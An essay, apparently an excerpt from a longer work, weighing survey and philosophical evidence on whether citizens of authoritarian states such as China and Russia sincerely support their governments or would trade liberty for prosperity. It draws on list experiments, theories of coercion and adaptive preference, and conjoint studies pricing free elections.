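Two online surveys in China in June and November 2020 found much more exaggeration. Each had about 2,000 respondents, selected to match the census on age, gender, income and province. Around 90% of respondents said they supported the government when asked directly, but the list estimates were between 50% and 70%. The table compares these surveys with two earlier ones. Nicholson and Huang ran the 2018 survey, and their paper *Making the List* (2022) reports the 2012–13 figures, which come from work by the political scientist Wenfang Tang.

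| Survey | View | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, face to face | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% |
| 2018, online | Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% |
| 2018, online | Trusts the local government | 72% | 67% |
| 2020, online | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| 2020, online | Thinks the government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
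| 2020, online | Thinks China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg 2018) also found large gaps, of 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang report that a later version put the gap for confidence in the central government at 25 points.

The surveys asked different questions of different kinds of people, so these differences don't show that Chinese people became more afraid between 2012 and 2020. Of the three surveys in the table, only Tang's had a nationally representative sample, but its respondents may have had less privacy. The other items on its list included facts that someone could check, such as whether the respondent attended a sports match every week. Interviewers for surveys of this kind have also seen people count the items on their fingers.

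The 2020 surveys also asked people whether they would protest against the government, and if not, why not. In June, 22% said they would and 64% said they would not. Of those who would not, 92% said it was because they supported the government's policies and 8% because they feared the consequences. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear of repression kept them from protesting.

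The 8% is a share of the 64% of respondents who said they would not protest, while the 40% is a share of all respondents. The fair comparison is between the about 5% of all respondents who admitted to fear directly and the nearly 40% who did so through the list.

Part of that difference may come from the format of the questions. Someone who both liked the government's policies and feared the police had to pick one reason when asked directly, but could count the list's statement about fear without denying that they liked the policies. The direct question also had no option for people who thought that protest was pointless or that others would do it for them. So the 92% who cited support for the government included anyone who stayed at home for those reasons and didn't want to claim to be afraid.

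The researchers consider 50–70% an upper bound on support for the Communist Party, because people who worry about online surveillance might not trust a list experiment either. The range is an upper bound only if list experiments do not undercount support for some other reason.

Blair and colleagues pooled 21 comparisons in which researchers had expected people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian regime. On average, direct questions found 14 points more support than list experiments did. But according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects some of the published figures, there is an even chance that the true gap in a new setting would lie between 4.5 and 23.9 points. The 95% range runs from −14 to +42 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular country. Blair and colleagues also stress that they did not validate the method, because nobody knows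 how many people really support these governments.

### When the list itself undercounts

People may undercount the items on a list even if they have nothing to hide, and the undercount grows with the length of the list. Researchers call this artificial deflation. Suppose, for example, that 85% of people support the leader and that they support 1.10 of the other three politicians on average. The group with four names should then average 1.95. If the extra name makes people miss another 0.15 items on average, the average falls to 1.80, and the researchers estimate the leader's support at 70%. They might conclude that 15% of the public had lied to pollsters when nobody had.

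Frye and colleagues checked for this with placebo lists, which replace Putin with someone Russians can safely support or reject. In 2015 they used Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader. Support for Castro was 60% when they asked directly and nine points lower in the list experiment, which suggests the small gap for Putin was probably artificial too.

The researchers returned to the question in 2020 and 2021, when Putin's approval had fallen and the government had become more openly repressive. The list estimates of his support were 9 to 23 points below the direct figures, and in some cases as low as 40%. Estimates for three placebo figures were also 12 to 22 points lower with the lists: Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president for the Communist Party. Without these placebos, the gap for Putin would have looked like strong evidence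 of hidden opposition.

| Survey | Name added to the list | Direct question | List experiment | Gap | Gap as a share of the direct figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% | 23 points | 37% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 points | 39% |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% | 23 points | 33% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 points | 36% |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 points | 40% |
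| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 points | 25% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 points | 26% |

Grudinin's gap seems smaller than the others, but he also had fewer supporters. Within each survey, the list estimates were lower than direct support by about the same proportion for each person, as the last column shows. We would expect this if respondents were miscounting. It would be a strange coincidence if they were hiding their views of Putin, Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin to the same degree.

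Lists of everyday statements have this problem too. When Frye and colleagues tried them in June 2022, using statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", the gap grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

Frye and colleagues don't know why the undercount was larger than in 2015. The interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, and the polling company had taken over the random assignment, but neither change obviously explains it. Random answering doesn't explain it either, because it should pull every estimate towards 50%, whereas Castro's fell from 56% to 34% and Grudinin's started at 30% and moved further from 50%. They also mention an online experiment in which the list overcounted Putin's supporters, so researchers cannot apply the same correction to every list experiment.

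The opposition leader Alexei Navalny did not fit the pattern. Early in 2021, soon after the police had arrested him, 20% to 22% of Russians said directly that they supported him. The lists gave estimates of 15% to 23%, so there was little or no gap. If the lists undercounted Navalny's supporters by the same proportion as everyone else's, his real support would have been between about 24% and 37%, and many people would have been hiding it.

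In a policy memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of researchers on the region, Frye and colleagues considered three readings of the results up to 2021:

- The lists are roughly right. Putin was then much less popular than polls suggested, perhaps with less than 50% support. But Russians must also have been pretending to like Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin, while feeling free to admit that they supported a jailed opposition leader.
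- The lists undercount everyone. Putin was then about as popular as the polls suggested, and Navalny was more popular.
- The lists undercount different politicians by different amounts. In that case they cannot tell us how popular anyone is.

They prefer the second reading, which seems the most plausible. People may have been honest about Putin but not about Navalny because disapproving of the president was probably less dangerous than backing a man he had put in prison. More than a third of respondents in early 2021 did not say that they approved of Putin, and Navalny's hidden supporters could have come from this group.

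Even on the second reading, some respondents may be lying about Putin. Each list estimate has a margin of error of about nine or ten points, so his gap could differ from Castro's by ten points or more even though the two look similar. Frye and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out some exaggeration of his support in the direct polls.

The Russian results also cast doubt on the Chinese estimates. An undercount as large as the one in Russia in 2021 would eliminate the 14-point gap that Nicholson and Huang found for the central government, and most of the gap in the 2020 surveys. But the Russian interviews took place face to face and the Chinese ones online, so the undercount in China may have been different.

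### Signs of fear that miscounting does not easily explain

In April 2022, Chapkovski and Schaub surveyed 3,000 Russians, recruited through a website for paid online tasks, about the war in Ukraine. Asked directly, 68% supported the actions of the Russian armed forces, while the list estimate was 53%. The two methods gave similar results among people who said they liked taking risks, but among the risk-averse, support fell from 66% when asked directly to 46% in the list estimate. Miscounting alone should produce about the same gap in both groups, so the difference suggests that some people were hiding their views. The respondents were younger and better educated than most Russians, so the figures don't describe the country as a whole.

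The 2020 surveys in China found a similar contrast between ethnic groups. When asked directly, ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, their estimated support was about 20 percentage points lower than that of Han Chinese. Minorities in China face more repression, so they have more reason to exaggerate their support. Miscounting could produce this reversal only if minority respondents were much worse at counting the items than Han respondents.

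Nicholson and Huang's survey offers another check because it used the same basic list for both levels of government: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. Adding the central government to this list should have confused people as much as adding the local government, yet the gap was 14 points for the central government and 5 for the local one. The difference is in the direction we would expect if people were more careful when talking about Beijing, but the estimates are too imprecise to make much of it.

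Nicholson and Huang also measured how much people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. The more respondents did this, the more likely they were to overstate their trust in the central government, which suggests that some were being polite or conventional rather than fearful.

Some researchers look instead at how many people refuse to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* reports that citizens of many authoritarian countries skip questions about the regime no more often than citizens of democracies do, which raises doubts that they are widely faking their support. Self-censorship was higher where nobody could compete in elections for the top office. But a low refusal rate is weak evidence of honesty, because refusing can look suspicious and a frightened person might find it safer to give the approved answer.

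Direct approval figures from repressive countries are unreliable, and nobody knows exactly how to correct them. But even if we accept the lowest estimates, substantial support usually remains. About half of Chinese respondents in 2020 thought their system of government was best, and about 40% of Russians supported Putin at his lowest point in the 2021 list experiments. These figures are incompatible with the claim that everyone secretly opposes the government.

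### People who may have no opinion to hide

The sociologist Grigory Yudin, in *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning*, rejects the attempt to separate support from fear. List experiments assume, following Kuran's theory of preference falsification, that people have a political preference and decide whether to reveal it. Yudin argues that most people under authoritarian rule stay out of politics. They believe they can't change anything, so they find it easier and safer to have no view. When a pollster asks for one, they make one up on the spot, based on what they think the pollster expects.

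Unlike Americans, Russians cannot turn to a rival if they disapprove of the president, so Yudin thinks they hear the approval question as a request to show loyalty. He compares their answer to that of a churchgoer who responds to "Christ is risen" without either lying or reassessing the evidence. He adds that many people who approve mean only that any other government would be just as bad or worse.

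Yudin estimates that 5% to 10% of people lie out of fear. He also doubts that the surveys reach ordinary Russians, or that someone who may be busy when an interviewer comes to the door can manage to count how many statements they agree with. Those who let the interviewer in may also differ from those who don't. In Frye and colleagues' surveys from 2020 to 2022, the cooperation rate was between 43% and 54%.

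Placebo lists cannot answer this objection, because they help researchers find out whether people would answer differently in private, but not what the answer means. If Yudin is right, an estimate of 80% might be accurate and still not measure anything we would normally call support. But his argument also undermines the opposite claim, because people without political preferences are not secret opponents.

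He probably goes too far in treating approval as a ritual. Ritual answers should stay much the same from month to month, but Putin's ratings moved considerably in 2026:

- The state pollster VTsIOM put his approval at 65.6% in April, the lowest since the invasion of Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Putin's approval rating falls to lowest since before Ukraine war* (2026).
- The independent Levada Center put it at 79% in the same month, according to Meduza's *Putin's approval rating falls to its lowest point since Russia's full-scale invasion* (2026).
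- Levada's figure then fell by five points in June to 74%, as NV's *Putin's approval slides 5 percentage points in one month* (2026) recounts.
- VTsIOM's figure had recovered to 72.3% by late November, according to Vedomosti's *ВЦИОМ отметил рост доверия к Путину* (2026).

Levada Center's *Рейтинги ноября 2026 года* (2026) links a worsening public mood that summer to drone attacks and petrol problems. In November, 57% of respondents thought the country was going in the right direction and 26% thought it was going in the wrong one. Events evidently affect at least some Russians' answers, and about a quarter of respondents are willing to give a pollster an unwelcome answer.

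All of these are answers to direct questions, so changes over time are easier to interpret than levels. If about the same number of people lie every month, a fall of five points still reflects a change of opinion. But the level depends heavily on who asks. In April, the two pollsters differed by 13 points, almost as much as the average gap between direct questions and lists. The state pollster found less approval, the reverse of what we might expect if people were simply telling the government what it wanted to hear.

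### Why honest approval does not measure a trade

Even if a perfect survey showed that 70% of citizens sincerely approved of their government, we would still need to know why they approved and what they would give up before concluding that they had traded liberty for prosperity.

Dishonest answers may account for some of the survey evidence that economic benefits raise approval. In a hypothetical country, half of the people who receive a new pension trust local officials, and so do half of everyone else. If pensioners feel more pressure to sound grateful, 70% of them might claim to trust officials, compared with 60% of everyone else. A researcher would then conclude that pensions raise trust by 10 points, although they have no effect on it.

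Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, found signs of such a problem in China. They compared a 2014 national survey that asked people directly whether they trusted local officials with a 2015 one that used a list experiment. In the direct answers, trust was higher where social welfare had expanded, but in the list data this relationship disappeared or reversed. Results for trust in the central government were similar. The comparison doesn't prove that welfare has no effect, because the two surveys were different and list experiments can go wrong in the ways already described. But it weakens one of the main pieces of evidence for performance legitimacy in China.

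People also approve of leaders whose decisions they reject. Koneva (2025), in *The Ratings Game of Vladimir Putin*, describes a Russian survey from September 2024 in which 77% approved of Putin's performance. Of those who approved, 75% did not want another military mobilisation, and 83% wanted the authorities to put domestic problems first. Only 25% of all respondents approved of Putin, had voted for him and thought that he rarely made mistakes. This last test is too strict, since people in democracies also support leaders they consider fallible. Koneva acknowledges that a leader's views never match those of all supporters. Still, the survey shows how little we can infer from approval about what people want.

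Nicholson and Huang tested more directly whether people who trust a government will give it more power. They ran their survey shortly after China removed presidential term limits. Among those who took a side when asked directly, about 60% said they supported the change. The list experiment's estimate for the same people was about 37%. Its margin of error is wide enough that a majority may have supported the change, and part of the gap may be artificial. But 77% trusted the central government even in the list experiment. Many Chinese citizens therefore seem to trust their government sincerely without wanting to remove a limit on its power.

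An approval question offers no other government and sets no price, so a person can honestly answer "yes" while also wanting free elections.

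## When acceptance counts as consent

A bargain requires people to agree to their government, not just put up with it. According to one old theory, people give tacit consent (agreement shown by conduct) by staying in a country they could leave. The Scottish philosopher David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant or artisan has no free choice to leave, because he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who stays because he would drown if he jumped overboard. Staying under those conditions does not show that the man consents to the captain's authority.

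Hume also argued that people can consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. He thought most people believe they owe their ruler obedience by birth, so it would be absurd to treat their obedience as a choice. This applies even to citizens who have the money and documents to leave. For Hume, the truest example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

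Hume then imagined a usurper whose troops keep such good order for ten or twelve years that nobody rebels or even complains. A foreign army restores the old prince, and the people rejoice. If living quietly under the prince counts as consent, living quietly under the usurper must have counted too, although the people hated him. Hume also described how such rulers survive: they stop their enemies from meeting or learning how many of them there are. Kuran built his model on a similar idea some 240 years later.

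Unlike the usurper, who offers his subjects nothing, a ruler who makes people richer seems to give them a reason to accept his rule. We therefore need a way to tell an offer from a threat.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern work on this distinction starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held, in simplified form, that one person coerces another when:

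- the coercer wants to stop the other person from doing something
- the coercer credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it worse than not doing it
- the other person doesn't do it, partly to avoid that consequence.

Threats and offers can have the same form. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it might be an offer from a company selling a life-saving drug. The difference depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than the baseline, but refusing an offer does not. A person who refuses a robber gets hurt when they would otherwise have walked home safely, while a person who refuses a travel agent goes without a holiday, as they would have anyway.

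The right baseline is not always clear. In Nozick's best-known example, an owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick resolved this by using the baseline that the recipient of the proposal would prefer, so the slave faces a threat.

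A ruler may promise rising incomes to people who stay out of politics and threaten to imprison those who organise against the government. Philosophers call this combination of offer and threat a "throffer". On the baseline account, it counts as a threat because a person who refuses ends up worse off than normal. The threat of prison remains even if the prosperity is real and welcome.

The usual course of events is a poor baseline for judging a ruler's offer, because the ruler's own past conduct can lower it. Suppose a government has spent ten years arresting people almost at random and then promises to leave alone anyone who avoids politics. The offer looks generous compared with those ten years, and it would look even better if the government had behaved worse. Citizens may be sincerely grateful, as a slave might be for a morning without a beating, but their gratitude does not show that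 they would have chosen these terms over freedom from both random and political arrest.

The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island whose only employer pays a pittance and prevents anyone from building a boat. The wage is better than starving, but Zimmerman considered the offer coercive because he thought it should be compared with what the worker could have had without the employer's interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement over whether such offers are coercive is partly about words, since the coercion may lie in blocking the boats rather than in offering the job. Either way, accepting the job doesn't show that the worker prefers the island to the mainland. A ruler who bans rival parties and then offers growth is in the employer's position. We can't say exactly what citizens would have had without the ban, but they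 might have had both growth and rival parties.

Nozick's account also implies that a threat doesn't necessarily coerce everyone it applies to. A loyal citizen who has never wanted to protest does not stay quiet to avoid prison, so a law against protest doesn't coerce that citizen in Nozick's sense. Kiener's *Coercion* gives a similar case, in which a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. An onlooker couldn't tell whether the victim acted out of pity or fear.

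Coercion alone does not show that a population has not consented. Every state threatens people who break its laws, and Kiener notes that many philosophers regard a police officer's order to drop a gun as both coercive and legitimate. The target of the threat matters more for consent. A government that jails people for evading a tax can still learn whether the public accepts the tax if people can campaign against it. If it also jails the campaigners, it removes the public's means of refusing.

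### Choices with no acceptable alternative

In her reply in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti judges whether a choice is voluntary by the reason for it rather than by the kind of proposal. She holds that a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. What counts as acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being, so someone who insists on champagne can't claim that a party serving only beer and water left them no choice.

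*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) recounts two of Serena Olsaretti's examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way. She is free to leave, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy's city is surrounded by a fence she cannot cross, but she likes the city and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily even though she is not free to leave.

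A contented citizen of a police state is like Wendy, and an opponent who keeps quiet to avoid prison is more like Daisy. Both women stay, so we cannot tell from their staying which of them is content.

People's reasons also depend on what they believe. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could have refused safely, but she acts non-voluntarily because she believes that refusing would get her killed. A second manager, Grace, thinks the robber's gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily even though the gun is loaded.

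Censorship and propaganda can put citizens in Hilda's position. A citizen who has always heard that elections lead to civil war may support one-party rule because the alternative seems to be death. If that belief is false, the citizen has an acceptable alternative without knowing it. By Colburn's reasoning, such support is sincere but not voluntary, even if nobody has threatened the citizen. Olsaretti accepts that beliefs matter, though she asks whether only some kinds of belief should count.

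Colburn argues that a choice is involuntary only if each alternative is bad enough in itself that we could not reasonably expect someone to bear it. An option does not become unacceptable just because another is far more attractive. If a free country offered its citizens a fortune to give up their votes, and those who refused kept their present lives, the people who took the money would be choosing voluntarily. Their choice would be good evidence that they valued the money more than their votes. So the ruler's promise of higher incomes is not the reason that acquiescence under coercion is poor evidence of what people value.

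Critics have attacked the idea of an acceptable alternative as too vague. In Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critic complains that Olsaretti tries to force a matter of degree into a choice between just and unjust. This is a fair complaint about borderline cases. Penalties range from losing a promotion to spending ten years in prison, so any cut-off will look arbitrary. But anyone using acquiescence as evidence of values doesn't need a cut-off, since they can treat silence as weaker evidence the more people would lose by speaking.

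### Wants that shrink to fit

The people in the examples so far know what they want. But a person who can't have something may stop wanting it. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has formed an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit the available options. According to Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Elster applied the term only when the change happens without the person's control or awareness, so it excludes people who learn from experience that they dislike grapes or who deliberately train themselves to want less.

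The fox means it when he says he doesn't want the grapes, so a secret ballot or a perfect list experiment would record the same answer. Better surveys can help find people who conceal their preferences, but not people whose preferences have adapted. Elster suggested a different check. If a person wants something and is free both to have it and to go without it, necessity can't have produced the want. A citizen who is content without a vote, and could not have had one, fails this check. That does not prove that the contentment is adaptive, since the citizen might have been just as happy to go without a vote in a democracy.

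The economist Amartya Sen found a possible example of adaptation in a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how they are doing. The widows may have come to regard poor health as normal, but they may also have felt ill and thought it improper to complain.

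Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen on measuring quality of life, describes similar cases from her visits to India. Severely malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it and did not consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they petitioned local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were happy with the changes the programme brought and would not have chosen to go back. Their later view is better evidence than their earlier silence because by then they had experienced both ways of living, though it is imperfect because the programme also taught them what to value.

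Nussbaum objects that Elster's account covers too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she was probably better off for giving up the idea. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* likewise argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. Nussbaum thinks we can distinguish the harmful cases only if we know which goods people have a right to, such as food, physical safety and political equality. That may be the right way to decide what a government owes its citizens, but it does not help much in deciding whether people would trade liberty for prosperity, because it assumes that they should have liberty.

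The endowment effect makes that question harder even for people with no sour grapes. Nussbaum cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on this effect, the tendency to value an item more when one already owns it than when one could buy it. If votes work the same way, people who have always had one would want a lot in return for giving it up, while people who have never had one would give up little to get it. Both groups might be sincere and well informed. There may therefore be no single amount of prosperity for which people would trade their liberty, because the amount depends on which of the two they start with.

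### A quiet valley and a polite village

Long experience of defeat can similarly affect what people ask for. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political sociologist John Gaventa studied a poor Appalachian mining valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A London-based company owned most of the land, yet residents seldom challenged it. An observer looking only for open conflict might have concluded that they had few grievances.

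Gaventa traced their quiet back to the late nineteenth century, when the company acquired the land. He argued that its power worked in three ways. The company won open disputes. Many grievances never became disputes, because people who depended on the company for work and housing had reason not to raise them. And after losing repeatedly, people expected less and eventually stopped making demands. As evidence that they had not been content, Gaventa pointed out that some residents began to challenge the company over issues such as land and taxes as they gained some independence from it through community organisations. This doesn't show what every silent resident had wanted, and the organisers may have helped to create new demands. But if the residents had been satisfied, gaining a little independence should not have led them to complain.

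The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott warned against assuming that powerless people have lost their desires. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village where harvesting machines had taken paid work away from the poor. Poor villagers were mostly respectful towards the rich in public, but mocked and criticised them in private. Some also worked slowly, stole small amounts of rice or quietly avoided working for farmers who hired the machines. Nussbaum cites Scott's evidence, along with work on women in South Asia, to support her own observation that oppressed women often say one thing in front of the powerful and another to people they trust.

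Scott and Gaventa would explain the same public silence differently. If Scott is right about a particular place, people there know what they want but hide it, so a trusted listener can find out. If Gaventa is right, even a trusted listener might hear few demands, and new ones would appear only after people gained some power. Each explanation could be true of different people in the same village. Neither researcher studied a national dictatorship that delivered decades of growth, so their work shows how silence can mislead an observer but not how often it does.

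### Acceptance that power has produced

Some people believe the reasons their rulers give for ruling, and do not merely put up with being ruled. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, asks when such a belief counts in a government's favour. Williams starts from the idea that might does not make right, so a state that claims authority over people, and tells them it would be wrong to fight back, owes each of them a justification beyond its ability to win.

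People's acceptance of a justification is not always enough, because, as Williams observed, "people can be drilled by coercive power itself into accepting its exercise". He therefore proposed what he called the critical theory principle, that acceptance of a justification does not count if people accept it only because the coercive power it is meant to justify has led them to.

If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is not evidence that it is true, just as silence under threat is not evidence of consent. In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) also reads the principle as a test of knowledge, and argues that it conflicts with Williams's aim of drawing political standards only from political life.

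Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. Suppose three citizens believe that their government deserves to rule. One saw her family move from a shack to a flat with running water. Another learned at school that the government had ended poverty, and police have jailed everyone who might have told him otherwise. The third had both experiences. The principle disqualifies the second citizen's belief but not the first's, which came from her family's better housing rather than from coercion. It does not clearly settle the third case, and most people under a successful autocracy are probably in that position.

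A more serious objection is that every government shapes what its citizens believe. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, Przeworski quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's claim that the will of the people is the product of the political process, not its driving force. Leaders in a democracy also persuade citizens to want things, then respond to what they want. Przeworski concludes that a government that manipulates its people's preferences may still represent them. If institutional influence made preferences worthless as evidence, a Swede's attachment to elections would count for no more than a Chinese citizen's attachment to the Party.

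Williams's principle avoids part of this objection because it concerns coercive power, not influence in general. A teacher who praises democracy influences pupils, but the state does not usually jail people who tell them the teacher is wrong. The contrast isn't perfect, since democracies force children to attend school. Still, a belief that people hold after hearing its critics differs in practice from one they hold because the police have silenced the critics. The difference is one of degree, and researchers can partly test it. For example, when Chen and Yang's students in Beijing read uncensored news, their trust in the government fell but did not collapse.

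Przeworski's question about Mr Smith and Ms Zhou suggests that the objection does succeed against anyone who treats the preferences of people in democracies as the natural ones.

### Dismissing what people say

Theories of adaptive preference can also become an excuse not to listen. A critic who believes oppression has distorted people's wants can dismiss anything good they say about their lives, just as a critic can attribute any report of contentment to habitual fear. Nussbaum acknowledges that opponents call feminists totalitarian for criticising women's stated wishes.

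The philosopher Serene Khader developed this concern in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She accepts that deprivation can lead people to adopt preferences that harm them, but warns against concluding that they cannot think for themselves. Many have considered their situation carefully and are making the best of bad options. A woman who never asks for a larger share of her family's food may believe she deserves less, or she may have worked out that asking would lose her the support of relatives she needs. An outsider who assumes she believes she deserves less insults her and may give her the wrong kind of help. Khader therefore recommends treating a suspected adaptive preference as a reason to ask people more questions.

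The same caution applies to a former peasant in Chongqing who says that a good flat matters more than a vote. That person may remember hunger and know far more about poverty than the critic does. We should take the answer as evidence of what the person thinks now. It would be stronger evidence if the person could have had the vote, but that does not entitle the critic to assume that the person really values the vote more.

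Nussbaum's safeguard is to give people capabilities without requiring them to use those capabilities. In her approach, a government should ensure that people can take part in politics, but they may choose not to. This still overrides anyone who would rather nobody had a vote. But people who don't care about voting can stay at home, and their decision to do so is more informative because they could have voted.

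### Justifying a government and revealing values

The article *Critical Responsiveness* begins by distinguishing why people put up with others' power over them from whether they should. It then argues that a factual answer to the first question can help answer the second. But coerced acceptance can reveal what people value and still not justify a government, and its failure to reveal their values need not show that the government is unjustified.

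An essay in Liberty Matters (2015) points out that someone who obeys a demand to avoid a beating still reveals a preference for obeying over being beaten. That preference is real, but it gives the attacker no authority. The same can be true of a preference for wealth over liberty. Suppose a government has used its schools and police to raise a generation that sincerely ranks wealth above liberty. If these people later moved abroad and sold their new voting rights for cash, their choice would accurately reveal their values. By Williams's principle, their acceptance would still not justify the government that had instilled those values.

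Hume did not think governments needed consent to have authority. He called consent the best foundation where it exists, but thought it hardly ever does. He argued that people should obey because society could not survive without government, and that they should keep their promises for much the same reason. If he was right, a government that restores order after a civil war may deserve obedience even if its subjects are too frightened to reveal what they want. Williams agreed that order comes first, but did not think it was enough. He believed that some non-liberal states had been legitimate in the past, but that in the modern world only a liberal state could meet the demand for justification.

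A defender of an autocracy can concede that its people never agreed to trade liberty for prosperity and still argue that it governs well enough to deserve obedience. Similarly, proving that the government has no right to rule doesn't show that its citizens would have refused to give up their votes for a higher income.

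## What people choose when they have alternatives

People's choices reveal more about their values when they can refuse an offer without going to prison. Researchers have looked for such choices in survey experiments about imaginary societies, in elections held as dictatorships weakened, in migration, and in votes for leaders who restrict liberty. These choices are all better evidence than acquiescence under coercion, but some had no real consequences, and in others people could not choose liberty and prosperity separately.

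### The price of an election

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both. The societies varied at random in six features: the respondent's own income, the average income, free elections, public health care, inequality, and whether people got ahead through effort or connections.

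Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a society's rating. They then used income to put a price on the others:

price of free elections = effect of free elections ÷ effect of one extra average income

If free elections raise the rating twice as much as an extra average income does, their price is 200% of the average income. These are the income rises that would make up for losing each feature:

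| Feature given up | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health care | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| A society that rewards effort over connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |

Respondents on average incomes would have needed roughly three times as much money to accept a society without elections. The margins of error are wide, from about 126% to 347% in France, so the three countries may not really differ.

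When two societies were otherwise identical, about three quarters of respondents preferred the one with free elections. Adserà and colleagues calculated that incomes in the society without them would have to rise by about 400% in Brazil and France, and 500% in the United States, before a majority preferred it. But a slight majority of French respondents would have given up free elections for public health care and rewards for effort if the democratic society had neither.

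These prices are extrapolated far beyond the personal incomes on offer in the experiment, which ranged only from 80% to 125% of the national average. Nobody was offered a tripled income. The researchers assumed that each extra euro would matter as much as the last. If extra money matters less to people as they grow richer, the true price is higher. It could also be lower, because hypothetical money is easy to refuse and respondents might have accepted less if the offer had been real.

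### Lower prices in Asia

All three of those countries hold competitive elections, so their citizens were putting a price on something they already had. In a follow-up, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, surveyed eight countries in spring 2025, including Singapore and urban China. They added public safety to the list of features and offered a much wider range of incomes. The table shows how much free elections raised the chance that respondents chose a society, and the median income rise that would make up for losing them:

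| Country | Effect of free elections on choice | Median price, as % of average income |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 49 points | 170% |
| United States | about 25 points | 119% |
| Mexico | about 25 points | 90% |
| South Africa | about 25 points | 80% |
| Philippines | 19 points | 67% |
| India (urban) | 10 points | 46% |
| Singapore | 15 points | 41% |
| China (urban) | 9 points | 27% |

The American price is little more than half the 2023 estimate. The two surveys offered different features and incomes, and the researchers calculated the prices differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that Americans came to care less about elections. The American figure varies even within the 2026 paper, whose summary gives it as about twice the average income. The differences between countries are probably more reliable than any single price.

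The Chinese result is some of the strongest evidence that many people would trade liberty for prosperity. Respondents could choose either society, and choosing between two bundles of features did not require them to criticise their government. The typical respondent would have given up free elections for a rise in income equal to about a quarter of the national average, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Chinese public is secretly desperate to vote.

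But the same survey found that people in China's cities, on average, prefer a society with free elections when everything else is equal. They have stayed quiet under one-party rule despite this preference.

The low price may also partly reflect censorship and the fact that Chinese respondents have never chosen their national government. Across the eight countries, people who believed their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy valued free elections less, and a government can encourage that belief. Adserà and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show where people's values come from. But authoritarian rule can't be the whole explanation, because India has a long history of competitive elections and its price was nearly as low as Singapore's.

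People can also accept a low price for giving up elections because they are poor. In all eight countries, respondents asked for more money to give up elections when their incomes in the imaginary societies were higher. Elections affected their choices about as much as at lower incomes, but extra money mattered less to them. A poor person who sells a vote cheaply may therefore care about it as much as a richer person who refuses to sell.

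### Elections, liberties and safety

Free elections are only part of what people lose under an authoritarian government. Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, separated elections from civil liberties and from checks on the leader's power. They asked roughly 1,000 people in each of Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States which of two imaginary countries they would rather be born and grow up in. Each respondent compared three pairs of countries, with each country described by ten features.

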